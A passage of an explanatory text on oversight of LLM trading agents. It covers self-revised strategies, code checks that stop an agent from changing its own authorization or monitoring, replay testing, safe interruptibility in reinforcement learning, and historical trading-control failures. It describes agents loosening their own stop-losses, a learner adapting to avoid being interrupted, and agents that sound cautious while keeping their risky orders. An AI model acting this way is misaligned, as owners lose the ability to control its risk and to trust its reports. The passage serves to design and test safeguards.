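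An agent that revises its own strategy may loosen its own limits. Suppose the example account holds 5,000 shares bought at $100, with a rule to sell at $92, so the planned maximum loss is $40,000. The price falls to $94, and in its nightly review the agent decides that the share has support at $90 and moves the stop to $88. A week later the price is $89, and the agent moves the stop to $84. Each change has a plausible reason, but the stop never fires and the planned loss has doubled to $80,000.

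The other danger is changing the strategy to avoid a loss that was only bad luck. The skilled agent in the example account does worse than cash on about 47% of days. If it added a rule after each of those days, it would add about 120 rules a year to a strategy that had nothing wrong with it.

### How often to revise, and how much at once

*EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that trades 15 large US shares. At fixed intervals, a separate LLM call rewrites the agent's instructions based on the agent's recent reasoning and the returns that followed. The table averages results over three separate months of 2025 with GPT-5-mini. The last row shows the same calculation for an agent with the same tools but fixed instructions.

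| Trading days between revisions | Average return in a month | Average Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.97% | 3.25 |
| 5 | 1.78% | 3.67 |
| 7 | 1.54% | 3.50 |
| Never | 1.15% | 2.59 |

Daily revision did worse than no revision. Revising every five days did slightly better than every seven, but three months is too short to establish the best interval. In April 2025, when the market fell sharply and then recovered, the agent that revised itself every five days lost 6.6%, compared with 4.7% for the one with fixed instructions. It did better in the other two months, which were calmer.

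The size of each revision seems to matter too. *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a list of separate rules, such as cutting all optimistic forecasts by 30% when the VIX, an index of expected US stock volatility, is above 25. One LLM call looks for recurring errors on the 20 worst days, and another proposes edits to individual rules. Code keeps the new list only if it roughly matches or beats the best earlier one on a month of data that the edits did not use.

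This method returned 33.2% over the test periods on 16 AI-related shares, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Leaving the rules alone returned 7.3%, and editing them without first looking for recurring errors returned 7.1%. Letting the LLM rewrite the whole text freely lost 12.1%, even though the rewritten text had to pass the same check on unused data.

These results come from one group of shares over about six months of trading. On biotech shares, a rival system that updates its beliefs in free text did better, returning 18.8% compared with 12.7% for the rule-editing method. The rule edits also show how a revision can make an agent less cautious. For the AI shares, the process turned a rule that discounted recent price rises into one that followed them, and it revised the VIX rule to favour buying when volatility was high but falling. Both changes suited the 2025 rally. A looser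 rule will pass a test that scores only returns if taking risks happens to be profitable in the test month.

Testing many revisions also makes it easy to mistake luck for skill. Suppose an owner tries ten versions of a strategy on one quarter of data, and none has any skill. In the example account, one quarter's result has a standard deviation of $500,000. If the versions trade independently, the best of the ten will beat cash by about $770,000 on average, purely by luck. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for developing trading strategies that reduces this problem. The system compares versions on one period, tests the winner once on a separate final period, and never feeds that result back into the search. An agent that revises itself every night uses up fresh data quickly, so it can seldom run such a test on returns.

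### What AllPath's agent may change

Besides its thesis (the reason for the position) and its rules, each AllPath strategy file has an authorization level, which sets whether a person must confirm orders, and a status, which determines whether code monitors the strategy. Before a revision takes effect, code makes three integrity checks:

1. The current file must be identical, byte for byte, to the one the agent worked from.
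2. The new version number must be higher than the old one.
3. Only the thesis and the rules may differ.

If a proposal fails any check, it returns to the queue and the strategy stays as it was.

The first check prevents an old draft from undoing a newer change. Without it, if the agent drafted a new buying rule on Monday and the operator raised the stop on Tuesday, approving the draft on Wednesday would restore the old stop. A reviewer found a fault of this kind in AllPath before it went into use. The second check keeps the history in order. The third freezes the authorization and status fields, so the agent can't give itself permission to trade without confirmation or turn off the monitoring of its own stops.

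None of these checks tests whether a revision increases risk, so a rule that sells at $160 is as valid as one that sells at $170. The agent can't edit the operator's caps on the value of each order and the number of trades per day, but it can rewrite the stops and position caps in a strategy's rules.

Self-revision can also repair a limit. The first proposal, in August 2026, was for an Nvidia strategy that allowed buying only while the position's weight was below 12. The file recorded weights as decimals (20% was 0.2), so every possible weight was below 12 and the cap had no effect. The agent noticed the error and proposed caps of 0.16 and 0.2, which the operator approved.

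### AllPath with and without approval

From 11 to 27 August, Zhang ran the nightly revisions under a rule that the operator had to approve every proposal. From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, any proposal that passed the code checks took effect automatically. Revisions that came out of the operator's chats with the agent needed approval throughout.

| | Nightly revisions, human approval | Nightly revisions, automatic approval | Chat revisions during the automatic period |
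|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 6 | 56 | 57 |
| Applied | 4 | 56 | 53 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | None; approval not required | 1 |
| Rejected by the integrity checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to a decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes | Not reported |

The other three chat revisions were old drafts that newer ones replaced.

Both vetoes came after chip shares had risen so far that the agent's rules for buying on a dip could no longer fire. The agent proposed buying near the current price, and in one case also raising the position caps. The operator believed chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. Code could not have made that judgment, because the proposals were valid and their arguments were consistent. Zhang doesn't report whether vetoing the proposals saved money, so the vetoes show only that the operator and the agent disagreed.

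The 56 automatic revisions changed 20 strategies. Of the revisions that changed a stop price, four moved it closer to the market and five moved it further away. The agent was therefore not steadily loosening its limits, but nothing prevented it from doing so.

The agent also added 19 rules during this period, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were copies of one rule about selling options, which the agent had added to four strategies on the same night. An operator may remove a rule while reorganising a strategy, so removal doesn't prove that the rule was bad. The operator never restored the old value of any condition that the agent had edited, perhaps because the operator agreed with the edits or because a changed number is harder to notice than a new rule.

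The two regimes ran one after the other, not as a controlled experiment, and both the market and the kinds of revision the agent proposed changed between them. A second account, which mirrored the operator's real holdings without placing orders, joined the nightly reviews in mid-September and produced 24 of the 56 automatic revisions. The first regime had only two vetoes in six decisions, which is compatible with a true veto rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The chat revisions faced the same market as the automatic ones, but came out of conversations with the person who then approved them, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. Zhang, the operator, explained the vetoes only afterwards and doesn't claim that either regime is safer.

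### Why STEWARD's proposals cannot name its core

STEWARD changes its instructions more slowly. At the end of each quarter, an LLM called the Meta Reflector reads the current instructions of six agents and a summary of the last 90 days, which code prepares from the trading record. It may propose up to three lessons of no more than 300 characters each. Every lesson must cite a number from the summary and name the agent whose instructions it would change.

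That last field accepts only six names, which don't include the Risk Manager or the Position Reviewer, the agent that decides on sales during the day. Code discards any proposal that names either of them, so the Meta Reflector can't change their instructions this way. Lessons also can't change the order-sizing arithmetic or the hard limits, which are in code. Feng and colleagues call these protected parts the invariant core.

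Telling an LLM not to touch the limits would be weaker, because the LLM might not follow the instruction. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) covers two platforms where customers run crypto-trading agents. On one, the researchers required agents to state how far the price could move before the exchange forcibly closed a position bought with borrowed money. The agents did so in 45% of entries and chose the same position sizes anyway. Forced closures were more common after such statements (5.8%) than without them (1.2%), probably because the agents taking the most risk were the ones that made them. When a customer's written strategy conflicted with a setting for trading frequency, the setting took precedence on one platform and the text on the other. Where the text takes precedence, an agent that can edit its text can loosen the setting.

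STEWARD's core also reduces the harm from a badly placed stop, because its code buys fewer shares when the stop is wider. In AllPath, moving a stop further away on an existing holding raises the planned loss.

The core still allows more risk. The account was 56% invested on average and the cap is 90%, so a lesson could raise exposure by more than half without breaking a rule. The additional checks on wording are crude. They reject words such as "never", "always" and "override", so they would block "never buy just before earnings", which reduces risk, but allow a suggestion to take larger positions. Each agent can hold ten automatic lessons, after which each new one replaces the oldest, so a cautious lesson from a crash could disappear after a few calm years. People can also change the checks, as the builders did when they raised the length limit from 200 to 300 characters between the first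 and second cycles.

### Two quarterly cycles and a replay test

The first cycle covered 52 trading days. The Evening Analyst, the LLM that grades each day's trades, had marked 20 purchases as wrong. It attributed 14 of them to the Portfolio Manager buying despite a strong, still current bearish news event. That count doesn't show that the warnings were useful, since the Portfolio Manager may have ignored them just as often when making good purchases. The Meta Reflector proposed one lesson, to let such an event limit the size of a purchase, and rated its own confidence as low. Code withheld the lesson because it was 282 characters long and the limit at the time was 200.

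Feng and colleagues then measured what the lesson would have done, using a replay test. STEWARD saves the exact input of most LLM calls, so the same decision can run again with different instructions. The test has four steps:

1. Choose saved inputs where the lesson should matter, and control inputs where it should not.
2. Run the agent on each input with the old instructions and again with the new ones.
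3. Run the old instructions a second time, to see how much the agent's answers vary by chance.
4. Compare the decisions, and count only differences larger than that chance variation.

The test reran the Portfolio Manager on ten mornings when it had made purchases later graded "wrong", 15 in all. With its old instructions, it proposed ten of the 15 again. With the lesson added, it kept eight of those ten at nearly the same size, reduced one and increased one. Every change was within the range of chance variation, so the lesson made no measurable difference. The test took 35 LLM calls and cost $17.

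In the next quarter, wrong purchases from that cause fell from 14 to 3, although nobody had applied the lesson. If the code had accepted the lesson, the drop would have looked like proof that it worked. This is a good reason to test a revision by replay instead of comparing results before and after.

The second cycle, on 30 September, covered missed opportunities. Of 104 misses, 70 were shares that the system had failed to buy at a good price or early in a trend, and it had listed some of them on three or more evenings without acting. Under the new lesson, the Evening Analyst had to turn any such repeated miss into a suggested action, with a clear "take" or "wait" or a named obstacle. The lesson was 185 characters long and passed the checks, and code applied it as a single change that one command can undo.

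Replay found a modest effect. Feng and colleagues replayed ten evenings with repeated misses twice each, and the requested form appeared in 5 of the 20 replays, compared with none under the old instructions. It appeared in none of the eight replays of four control evenings, but that sample is small. If the lesson had the same 25% effect on control evenings, the form would still be absent from all eight replays about one time in ten.

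The lesson also failed at its main purpose. The agent named 25 of 64 repeated misses with it and 26 without it. The lesson depends on how often the system has missed a share before, and the Evening Analyst's input doesn't include that count. The replay found this problem for about $16, and the length and wording checks couldn't have found it. A list of misses will also tend to push the agent towards buying more, because in a rising market most shares it didn't buy look like mistakes.

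A replay shows whether a revision changes decisions, but 14 to 20 inputs are too few to show whether the new decisions earn more. A replay also holds each input fixed, so it can't show how small changes add up over weeks. It is still much better than reading the agent's explanations. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that placebo feedback could make agents sound more aware of risk, and that false audits could make them cautious without good reason. A reviewer should therefore compare the orders before and after a revision, and give less weight to how careful the agent sounds.

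### What pauses teach an agent that learns from rewards

STEWARD and AllPath revise text. Other trading programs use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's numerical settings to earn more reward, and pausing these programs can distort what they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wants the boxes brought in.

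Whether this happens depends on how the program learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action like this, where γ is a discount on future rewards:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

When a person interrupts an agent, they force its next action. Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, uses that forced action to estimate future reward. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still learns the best behaviour for a world without interruptions, provided that it keeps exploring and that some interruptions early in training don't take effect. Sarsa doesn't, unless it is changed to use the action it would have chosen itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy gradient methods, which are also common, have the same weakness as Sarsa, though a simple modification can sometimes fix it.

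A trading program with this weakness might learn to sell at a loss of $190,000 because a loss of $200,000 triggers a pause. An owner may welcome some of this caution around a loss limit. But the trigger then fires less often, so the owner learns less from it about how the program is doing, and the program may give up profitable trades in volatile shares.

Neither STEWARD nor AllPath retrains its LLM, so a pause doesn't change the model, but it can still affect the agent through its records. If the record for a month with two pauses shows only that returns were poor, a review might propose avoiding volatile shares. A person can read and reject that proposal, whereas in a reinforcement learner the same distortion would be spread through numerical settings. It is better to label the paused days than to delete them from the record, because pauses tend to follow losses and deletion would hide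 some of the worst days.

Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem. An agent that knows about a stop in advance should prepare for it without resisting it. For example, a trading agent could finish a half-built hedge before a quarterly review.

### Approval before a change, or review afterwards

Automatic approval is more useful for saving the operator's attention than for cutting the wait from 8.8 hours to two minutes. The US market closes for 17.5 hours overnight, so a typical decision on a nightly proposal can arrive before the next opening. AllPath's agent made a little over two automatic revisions per trading day, on top of a similar number from chat, and an operator who had to approve all of them might stop reading carefully.

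As a rough calculation for the example account, suppose a good revision earns $4,000 a day and a bad one loses $4,000 a day. Waiting for approval delays a good revision by at most one trading day, which costs up to $4,000. Without approval, a bad revision stays in force for about eight calendar days, or six trading days, and loses $24,000. If the person reliably spots bad revisions, requiring approval costs less whenever more than one revision in seven is bad. AllPath's operator vetoed two of six proposals and removed 11 of 19 added rules. If at least half of those judgments were right, requiring approval would have been the better choice for new rules.

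The same reasoning doesn't apply to every change, and code can classify the simple ones. For example, it can recognise that changing a rule from selling below $170 to selling below $160 makes it looser.

| Proposed change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A stop closer to the market, or a smaller position cap | Code applies it; a person reviews it within a week |
| A stop further away, a larger cap, or a new rule that can buy | A person approves it first |
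| A change that code cannot classify | A person approves it first |
| Account-wide limits, authorization, monitoring | Only a person may propose or make it |

Closer stops sell sound holdings more often, so an agent that can tighten stops on its own but not loosen them will gradually become too cautious. The weekly review should therefore look for stops to loosen as well as mistakes to undo. It should also compare the strategy with the last tested version, because small changes can add up, as when the stop in the example fell from $92 to $84 in two steps. Requests for approval should include the agent's reasons and a replay showing which orders the revision would have changed.

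## Why do triggers fail when they are needed?

A trigger with a sensible threshold can still fail. Somebody has to switch it on, its order has to reach the broker, and if it only raises an alarm, a person has to read the alarm and act. Agent builders and regulators have documented failures at each of these steps, as well as cases in which people responded to a breached limit by changing how they measured the risk.

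### Inactive stops

At one point, all four of AllPath's live strategies spent days with the status "draft". The monitor skips drafts, so none of their stop-losses could fire, yet every page displayed the strategies as normal. In the example file that Zhang publishes with the code, the stop-loss rule has the state "armed", but a line near the top gives the whole file the status "draft", so someone who read only the rule would think it worked.

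Zhang doesn't report whether any price crossed a stop in those days, so the gap may have caused no losses. Only the operator can activate a strategy, so this was an interface fault, not a decision by the LLM.

During a move to new infrastructure, people at Hygentra deliberately used a configuration flag to stop the company's trading engine from carrying out stop-losses or profit targets from 13 to 25 August 2026. Bitcoin rose 7.1% on 19 August and 7.3% on 21 August, while more than half of the agents' trades over the whole study were bets on falling prices. The company had been placing some real orders since July, so real money may have been at risk.

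The missing stops happened to improve returns. Other processes closed 30 positions during the outage, and when Naja and colleagues exclude them, one agent's summed returns fall from 37.0 to 29.6 percentage points and another's go from a gain of 9.9 to a loss of 4.7. An owner watching only profits would have had no reason to suspect a fault. When the engine resumed, it recorded overdue stops at their original prices, so the trade log may also understate how far prices had moved past them.

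A control can also disappear by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup's London trading firm asked its engineers to remove some checks that another system already made, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). A software bug also turned off the check for repeated orders. In May, the system began sending about 600 orders a second for one share, and it generated 1,066,493 before staff cancelled the original order. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup's own monitoring staff, who received no alert because the check that would have sent it was off.

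### Rules that fired without placing an order

Some of AllPath's rules fire once and then stay off until the operator re-arms them. In autumn 2026, the broker's system answered some option orders with a success message that had no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and marked five rules as fired, but the trades never happened. Until the operator noticed this in the trading journal, the five rules would have done nothing, however far prices moved.

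AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error. A more general safeguard marks a rule as fired only when the order appears in the broker's own list. The rule then needs a third state, "waiting", because a rule left armed while the list updates could sell the same shares twice. If the order hasn't appeared after five minutes, the code should alert the operator, who can check with the broker before re-arming the rule.

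A similar mistake misled the operator for 17 hours. AllPath showed an order sent at 16:27 on a Monday as filled at that time, but the broker didn't fill it until 9:34 on Tuesday. If the order had been a stop-loss, the account would have carried the risk overnight while its owner believed the shares had been sold.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

On 27 July 2012, Knight Capital began installing new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once started an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so the setting still started it on the eighth server. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when they added up to the full amount, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count without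 retesting Power Peg.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight missed warnings before a trading failure on 1 August 2012. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell short, and it lost more than $460 million.

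Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account collecting the positions had a $2 million limit, but no code connected that limit to the orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. One attempted fix removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made Power Peg run on those as well.

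The SEC found that Knight broke the market access rule, and noted that a second person checking the installation could have caught the missed server. The case strongly supports stopping first and diagnosing afterwards, because disconnecting the router did not require knowing about Power Peg.

Knight's router repeated a fixed mistake and made no judgments of its own, so the case doesn't show whether an LLM agent would notice that it had bought the same stock a thousand times or find a reason to continue. But a limit that no code enforces will fail to stop an LLM agent, just as it failed to stop the router.

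### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. This created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader's own check failed because a price feed was unavailable. One field on the screen should have multiplied the units by the index price of about $7,684. Without the feed, the software multiplied by −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

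The system then listed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with 18 lines visible. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a screen that showed a total of about $196 billion. The most useful warning was the soft limit on the value of the whole order, but without the price feed, it showed only that the system could not find the total.

| What happened to the order | Value |
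|---|---|
| Amount the trader meant to sell | $0.058 billion |
| Amount entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits on single shares | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system, for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic checks during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits and automatic suspensions stopped more than 90% of the order without needing anyone's attention, while the trader overrode every soft limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole order since 2013, and the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order.

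The people who were supposed to watch the trading did no better. The system sent 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the team that normally handled them was on leave. The desk covering for it was busy answering clients' questions about why the market had fallen and did not pass the alerts on. A second team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and that team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the order had ended. The trader discovered the mistake about 15 minutes after making it, after seeing a large negative position where there should have been a positive one. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

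A person made the original error, so the case does not show how often an LLM would make a similar one. An LLM could easily read 711 lines, though it might still approve them. The closest parallel is an owner who has to approve an agent's orders in batches. The approval screen for each batch should start with its total value and compare that with the account's usual orders, because the approver may read nothing else.

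### JPMorgan's new risk model

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in 20. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row. The cause was a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office responded by adopting a new VaR model on 30 January. Its risk immediately appeared to fall by half.

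The bank soon found that it had not implemented the model properly and went back to the old one. A risk committee had approved the model, but the trade publication CFO reports that an internal review found staff's spreadsheet calculations "error prone". Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own investigation found an error in a spreadsheet formula that lowered the VaR figure. The position eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, and the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined it in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

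The same change would be dangerous in the $10 million example account. Its typical daily move is $63,000, so its one-day VaR at the one-in-20 level is 1.645 × $63,000, or about $104,000. Suppose the limit is $100,000. A new model that halves the VaR estimate would lower it to $52,000. The agent could then almost double its holdings before the limit fired again, by which point the true VaR would be about $200,000.

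The new model doesn't explain the whole loss, because traders and managers also disregarded several other risk limits that quarter. The case also doesn't show that anyone chose the model to hide risk. An honest correction and an attempt to hide risk would look the same on the day of the change. An owner can tell them apart by running the old and new models side by side for a few months and keeping the old limit in force during that time.

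A limit loosened for a good reason can also stay loose for too long. Citigroup suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, it raised that threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the May 2022 mistake. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more of the order. Code should therefore reverse a temporary change on a set date unless someone renews it.

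People made all these changes, so locking an agent out of its own limits would not have prevented them. The owner of the example account could also adopt a rule for themselves that, for 20 trading days after a breach, a second person must approve loosening a limit or replacing the model behind it.

### How rare faults wear out attention

Suppose the example account has ten triggers that alert a person, and each fires by mistake on 1% of days. Together they produce about 25 false alarms a year. If the agent develops two real faults a year and the triggers catch 90% of them, they also produce an average of 1.8 real alarms. Only about one alarm in 15 is real, even though each trigger stays silent on 99% of ordinary days.

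Checking every alarm takes less than seven hours a year at 15 minutes each. The harder problem is that the person learns from experience to expect false alarms. There is about a one in four chance that the first 20 alarms, roughly nine months' worth, will all be false.

Adding triggers can make this worse. The table assumes that triggers fire independently on ordinary days, that twenty triggers catch 95% of faults, and that 60% of faults set off at least two of the ten.

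| Rule for alerting a person | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of ten triggers fires | 25 | 1.8 | 1 in 15 |
| Any of twenty triggers fires | 50 | 1.9 | 1 in 28 |
| At least two of ten fire on the same day | 1 | 1.2 | About half |

If a reviewer checks alarms carefully 90% of the time with ten triggers but only 70% of the time with twenty, the extra triggers reduce the faults caught from 1.6 a year to 1.3. Requiring two triggers to fire before raising an alarm makes each alarm much more likely to be real, but it also lets more faults through. It works less well in practice because one bad market day can set off several triggers at once. The two-trigger rule therefore suits alerts that wake someone at night, while single alarms can go into a daily list.

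The regulators' findings are consistent with people learning to ignore alarms. Knight's staff generally did not read the router's emails. Citigroup also had a warning in November 2020, when a trader closed a pop-up and sent a faulty order. The trader explained that such pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Regulators penalised both firms after large losses, so these cases do not show how often people elsewhere ignore alarms.

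Sorting alerts by size also helps. In May 2018, an exchange rejected both halves of a matched purchase and sale Citigroup was arranging for a client. The firm's monitoring screen did not link the two alerts or rank them by value, and staff worked through them in order. They dealt with the rejected purchase but saw the alert for the sale only after the closing auction ended. The unmatched purchase cost the firm $2.7 million. One message per event, with the total amount at risk in the first line, would suit a private owner better than one for each affected share.

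### How to test a trigger

A broken trigger looks the same as a working one until somebody needs it, so the owner has to fire it on purpose. The more often the owner does this, the less time a fault can stay hidden. If faults occur at a rate of λ a year and drills take place every τ years, the trigger is broken for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ λτ

The table assumes two hidden faults a year, each lasting until the next drill.

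| Time between drills | Share of the time the trigger is broken |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 21% |
| One month | 8% |
| One week | 2% |
| One day | 0.4% |

A daily drill can test the price feed, the sell rule, the order and the broker's reply for a few cents. Each morning, the agent's system could buy one $50 share under a rule that sells it at any price below $1,000, so the rule should fire at the next check. A separate program then looks for the sale in the broker's records and raises an alarm if it isn't there. This drill would have revealed Hygentra's disabled stops on the first day.

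A daily one-share test sale would not have revealed AllPath's four draft strategies, because the test strategy would have been active. It also does little to test a 3% loss limit that sells everything, which needs its own drill in a paper account. A trigger that passes twelve monthly drills could still fail up to about 22% of the time.

Drills should cover the whole path from the signal to the exchange. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, and the Prudential Regulation Authority noted that testing orders as they moved between systems could have exposed the gaps. Drills also need to be ended carefully. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

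Replaying a past crisis means feeding recorded prices through the trigger code to see what fires. During Citigroup's mistake, for example, an index of large continental European companies dropped within five minutes to just over 4% below its previous close, and the fall lasted only a few minutes. If the example account had held $9 million of those shares, it would have been down about $360,000, past its 3% daily limit. A half-hourly check would have had about a one in six chance of catching a five-minute fall, while stop orders at the broker might have sold shares near the bottom. An owner who sees this in a replay can decide which outcome is preferable before it happens with real money.

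A replay should also include broken inputs, such as a missing price, a broker's reply without an order number or a duplicated order. AllPath's builders had a reviewer attack each change this way before release. Zhang lists 20 defects, of which the reviews caught 13 and six appeared only in live operation. An owner learns less about the LLM from replays, because it may recognise a famous crash from its training data. Naja and colleagues relay that concern from a press test of an asset-allocation agent designed at JPMorgan.

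A trigger that has not fired for a long time may be broken. A heartbeat reveals a monitor that has stopped, but a monitor can run on time and still be unable to place an order. If a trigger should fire now and then, the owner can compare how often it has fired with the expected rate. The four-standard-deviation shock trigger is expected to fire 1.6 times a year, so it has only about a 4% chance of not firing for two years if firings are independent. Clustering makes such a gap more likely, but the owner should still check that the trigger works. Comparing rates is useless for a limit that the account reaches as rarely as STEWARD's 3% breaker.

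AllPath dealt with its inactive stops by adding a permanent "not monitored" badge wherever the system displays a strategy that the monitor skips. The badge covers only one known way of switching monitoring off, and a flag like Hygentra's would need its own badge. A more general method is to have code go through the broker's list of holdings every morning and verify that each one has an active stop, and that the monitor has checked that stop within the last hour. Every screen would then show a line such as "17 of 20 holdings protected; $1.5 million without an active stop". If the code can't complete the count, the line should report the whole account as unprotected.

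## What happens when many agents react to the same shock?

A trigger that protects one account can deepen losses when many accounts use it at once. Selling lowers prices, which pushes more accounts past their limits, and those accounts then sell too.

### Ten accounts with the same rule

Suppose ten accounts each hold $10 million of the same shares, and every $10 million of sales lowers the price by 0.6%. Each account follows the closing rule from the emergency plan described earlier, so code sells half its holdings when the day's loss reaches $300,000 and the rest at $500,000. One morning, bad news lowers the share price by 3%.

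| Stage | Only one account has the rule | All ten have it |
|---|---|---|
| After the news | Prices down 3.0%; account down $300,000 | Prices down 3.0%; each account down $300,000 |
| After the first sale | Prices down 3.3%; account down $321,000 | Prices down 5.8%; each account down $512,000 |
| After the second sale | No second sale | Prices down 8.5%; each account down $578,000 |

When all ten accounts follow the rule, only about a third of the fall comes from the news, and each account loses almost twice as much as it would if none of them had the rule. A review of any single account would find nothing wrong, because its limits triggered at the losses they were set for.

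Different limits across accounts help contain the fall. If four accounts had their first limit at 3% and the other six at 4.5% or more, the fall would stop at 4.1%. Owners can't see each other's limits, but they can avoid copying the same default.

A paused agent adds no sales to the loop, but it also stops buying, and with fewer buyers each remaining sale moves the price further.

Leveraged funds create a similar loop. A fund that promises twice a share's daily return must end each day with exposure worth twice its assets. Suppose a fund has $4 billion of assets and $8 billion of exposure, and the share falls 10%. The fund now has $3.2 billion of assets and $7.2 billion of exposure, so it must sell $800 million whatever its managers think of the share. UDN's *韓股今年第9度熔斷 個股槓桿型ETF如何加劇市場波動* reports that a Hong Kong fund of this kind tracking the Korean chipmaker SK hynix still had about $4 billion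 after shrinking 83% from its peak. In July 2026, South Korea's government announced plans to limit how much of their portfolios retail investors may put into leveraged funds, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026).

### What trading halts have done

Exchanges try to break the loop by halting trading. One of the best-known halts happened on 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the CFTC and the SEC, a fund's algorithm began selling about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures that day. It was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the futures market for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed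 and soon began to recover.

Individual shares fared worse because many trading firms' systems had paused automatically after sharp price moves. Pausing was a reasonable precaution for each firm, but it removed so many buyers that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their level minutes earlier.

US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% threshold triggered four halts in March 2020. South Korea's thresholds are 8%, 15% and 20%, and the first two trigger 20-minute halts, each followed by a 10-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

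| Halt | Threshold reached | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| US, 9 March 2020 | 7% | Down 7.6% |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 7% | Down 9.5% |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 7% | Down 12.0% |
| US, 18 March 2020 | 7% | Down 5.2% |
| South Korea, 28 July 2026 | 8% | Down 10.8% |
| South Korea, 15 October 2026 | 8% | Down 7.6% |
| South Korea, 6 November 2026 | 8% | Down 6.0% |

The index closed below the threshold on four of these seven days and above it on three. These counts are weak evidence of whether the halts worked, because nobody knows how those days would have ended without them. A halt can give buyers time to return when prices have fallen for lack of buyers, as in 2010, but it can't reverse bad news such as a pandemic.

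China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, its exchanges introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% market move and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% move. Both were triggered on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt traders could expect the closure within minutes of trading resuming. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility.

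A daily threshold can also miss a large fall spread over several days. In April 2025, the S&P 500 lost more than 10% over two days after the US announced new tariffs, but neither day's fall reached the 7% threshold. Days later, Japan's Osaka Exchange briefly halted trading in share index futures.

South Korea has used its breaker far more often. By 13 July 2026, the benchmark KOSPI index had triggered it 13 times since 2000, including seven times in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *South Korea’s Kospi Halts Trading After 8% Plunge; SK Hynix Slides 12%* (2026). Further halts on 28 and 29 July, 15 October and 6 November would bring the 2026 total to 11, matching the count in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026). The Korean news agency Yonhap counts ten.

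An agent's triggers have to allow for halts. During the October halt, the exchange accepted cancellations but no new orders, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). A closing rule that fired then couldn't have sold anything. The code should detect the halt, hold the order and recalculate the loss when trading resumes. Otherwise it may send an outdated order into the reopening auction along with everyone else's.

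### The magnet effect

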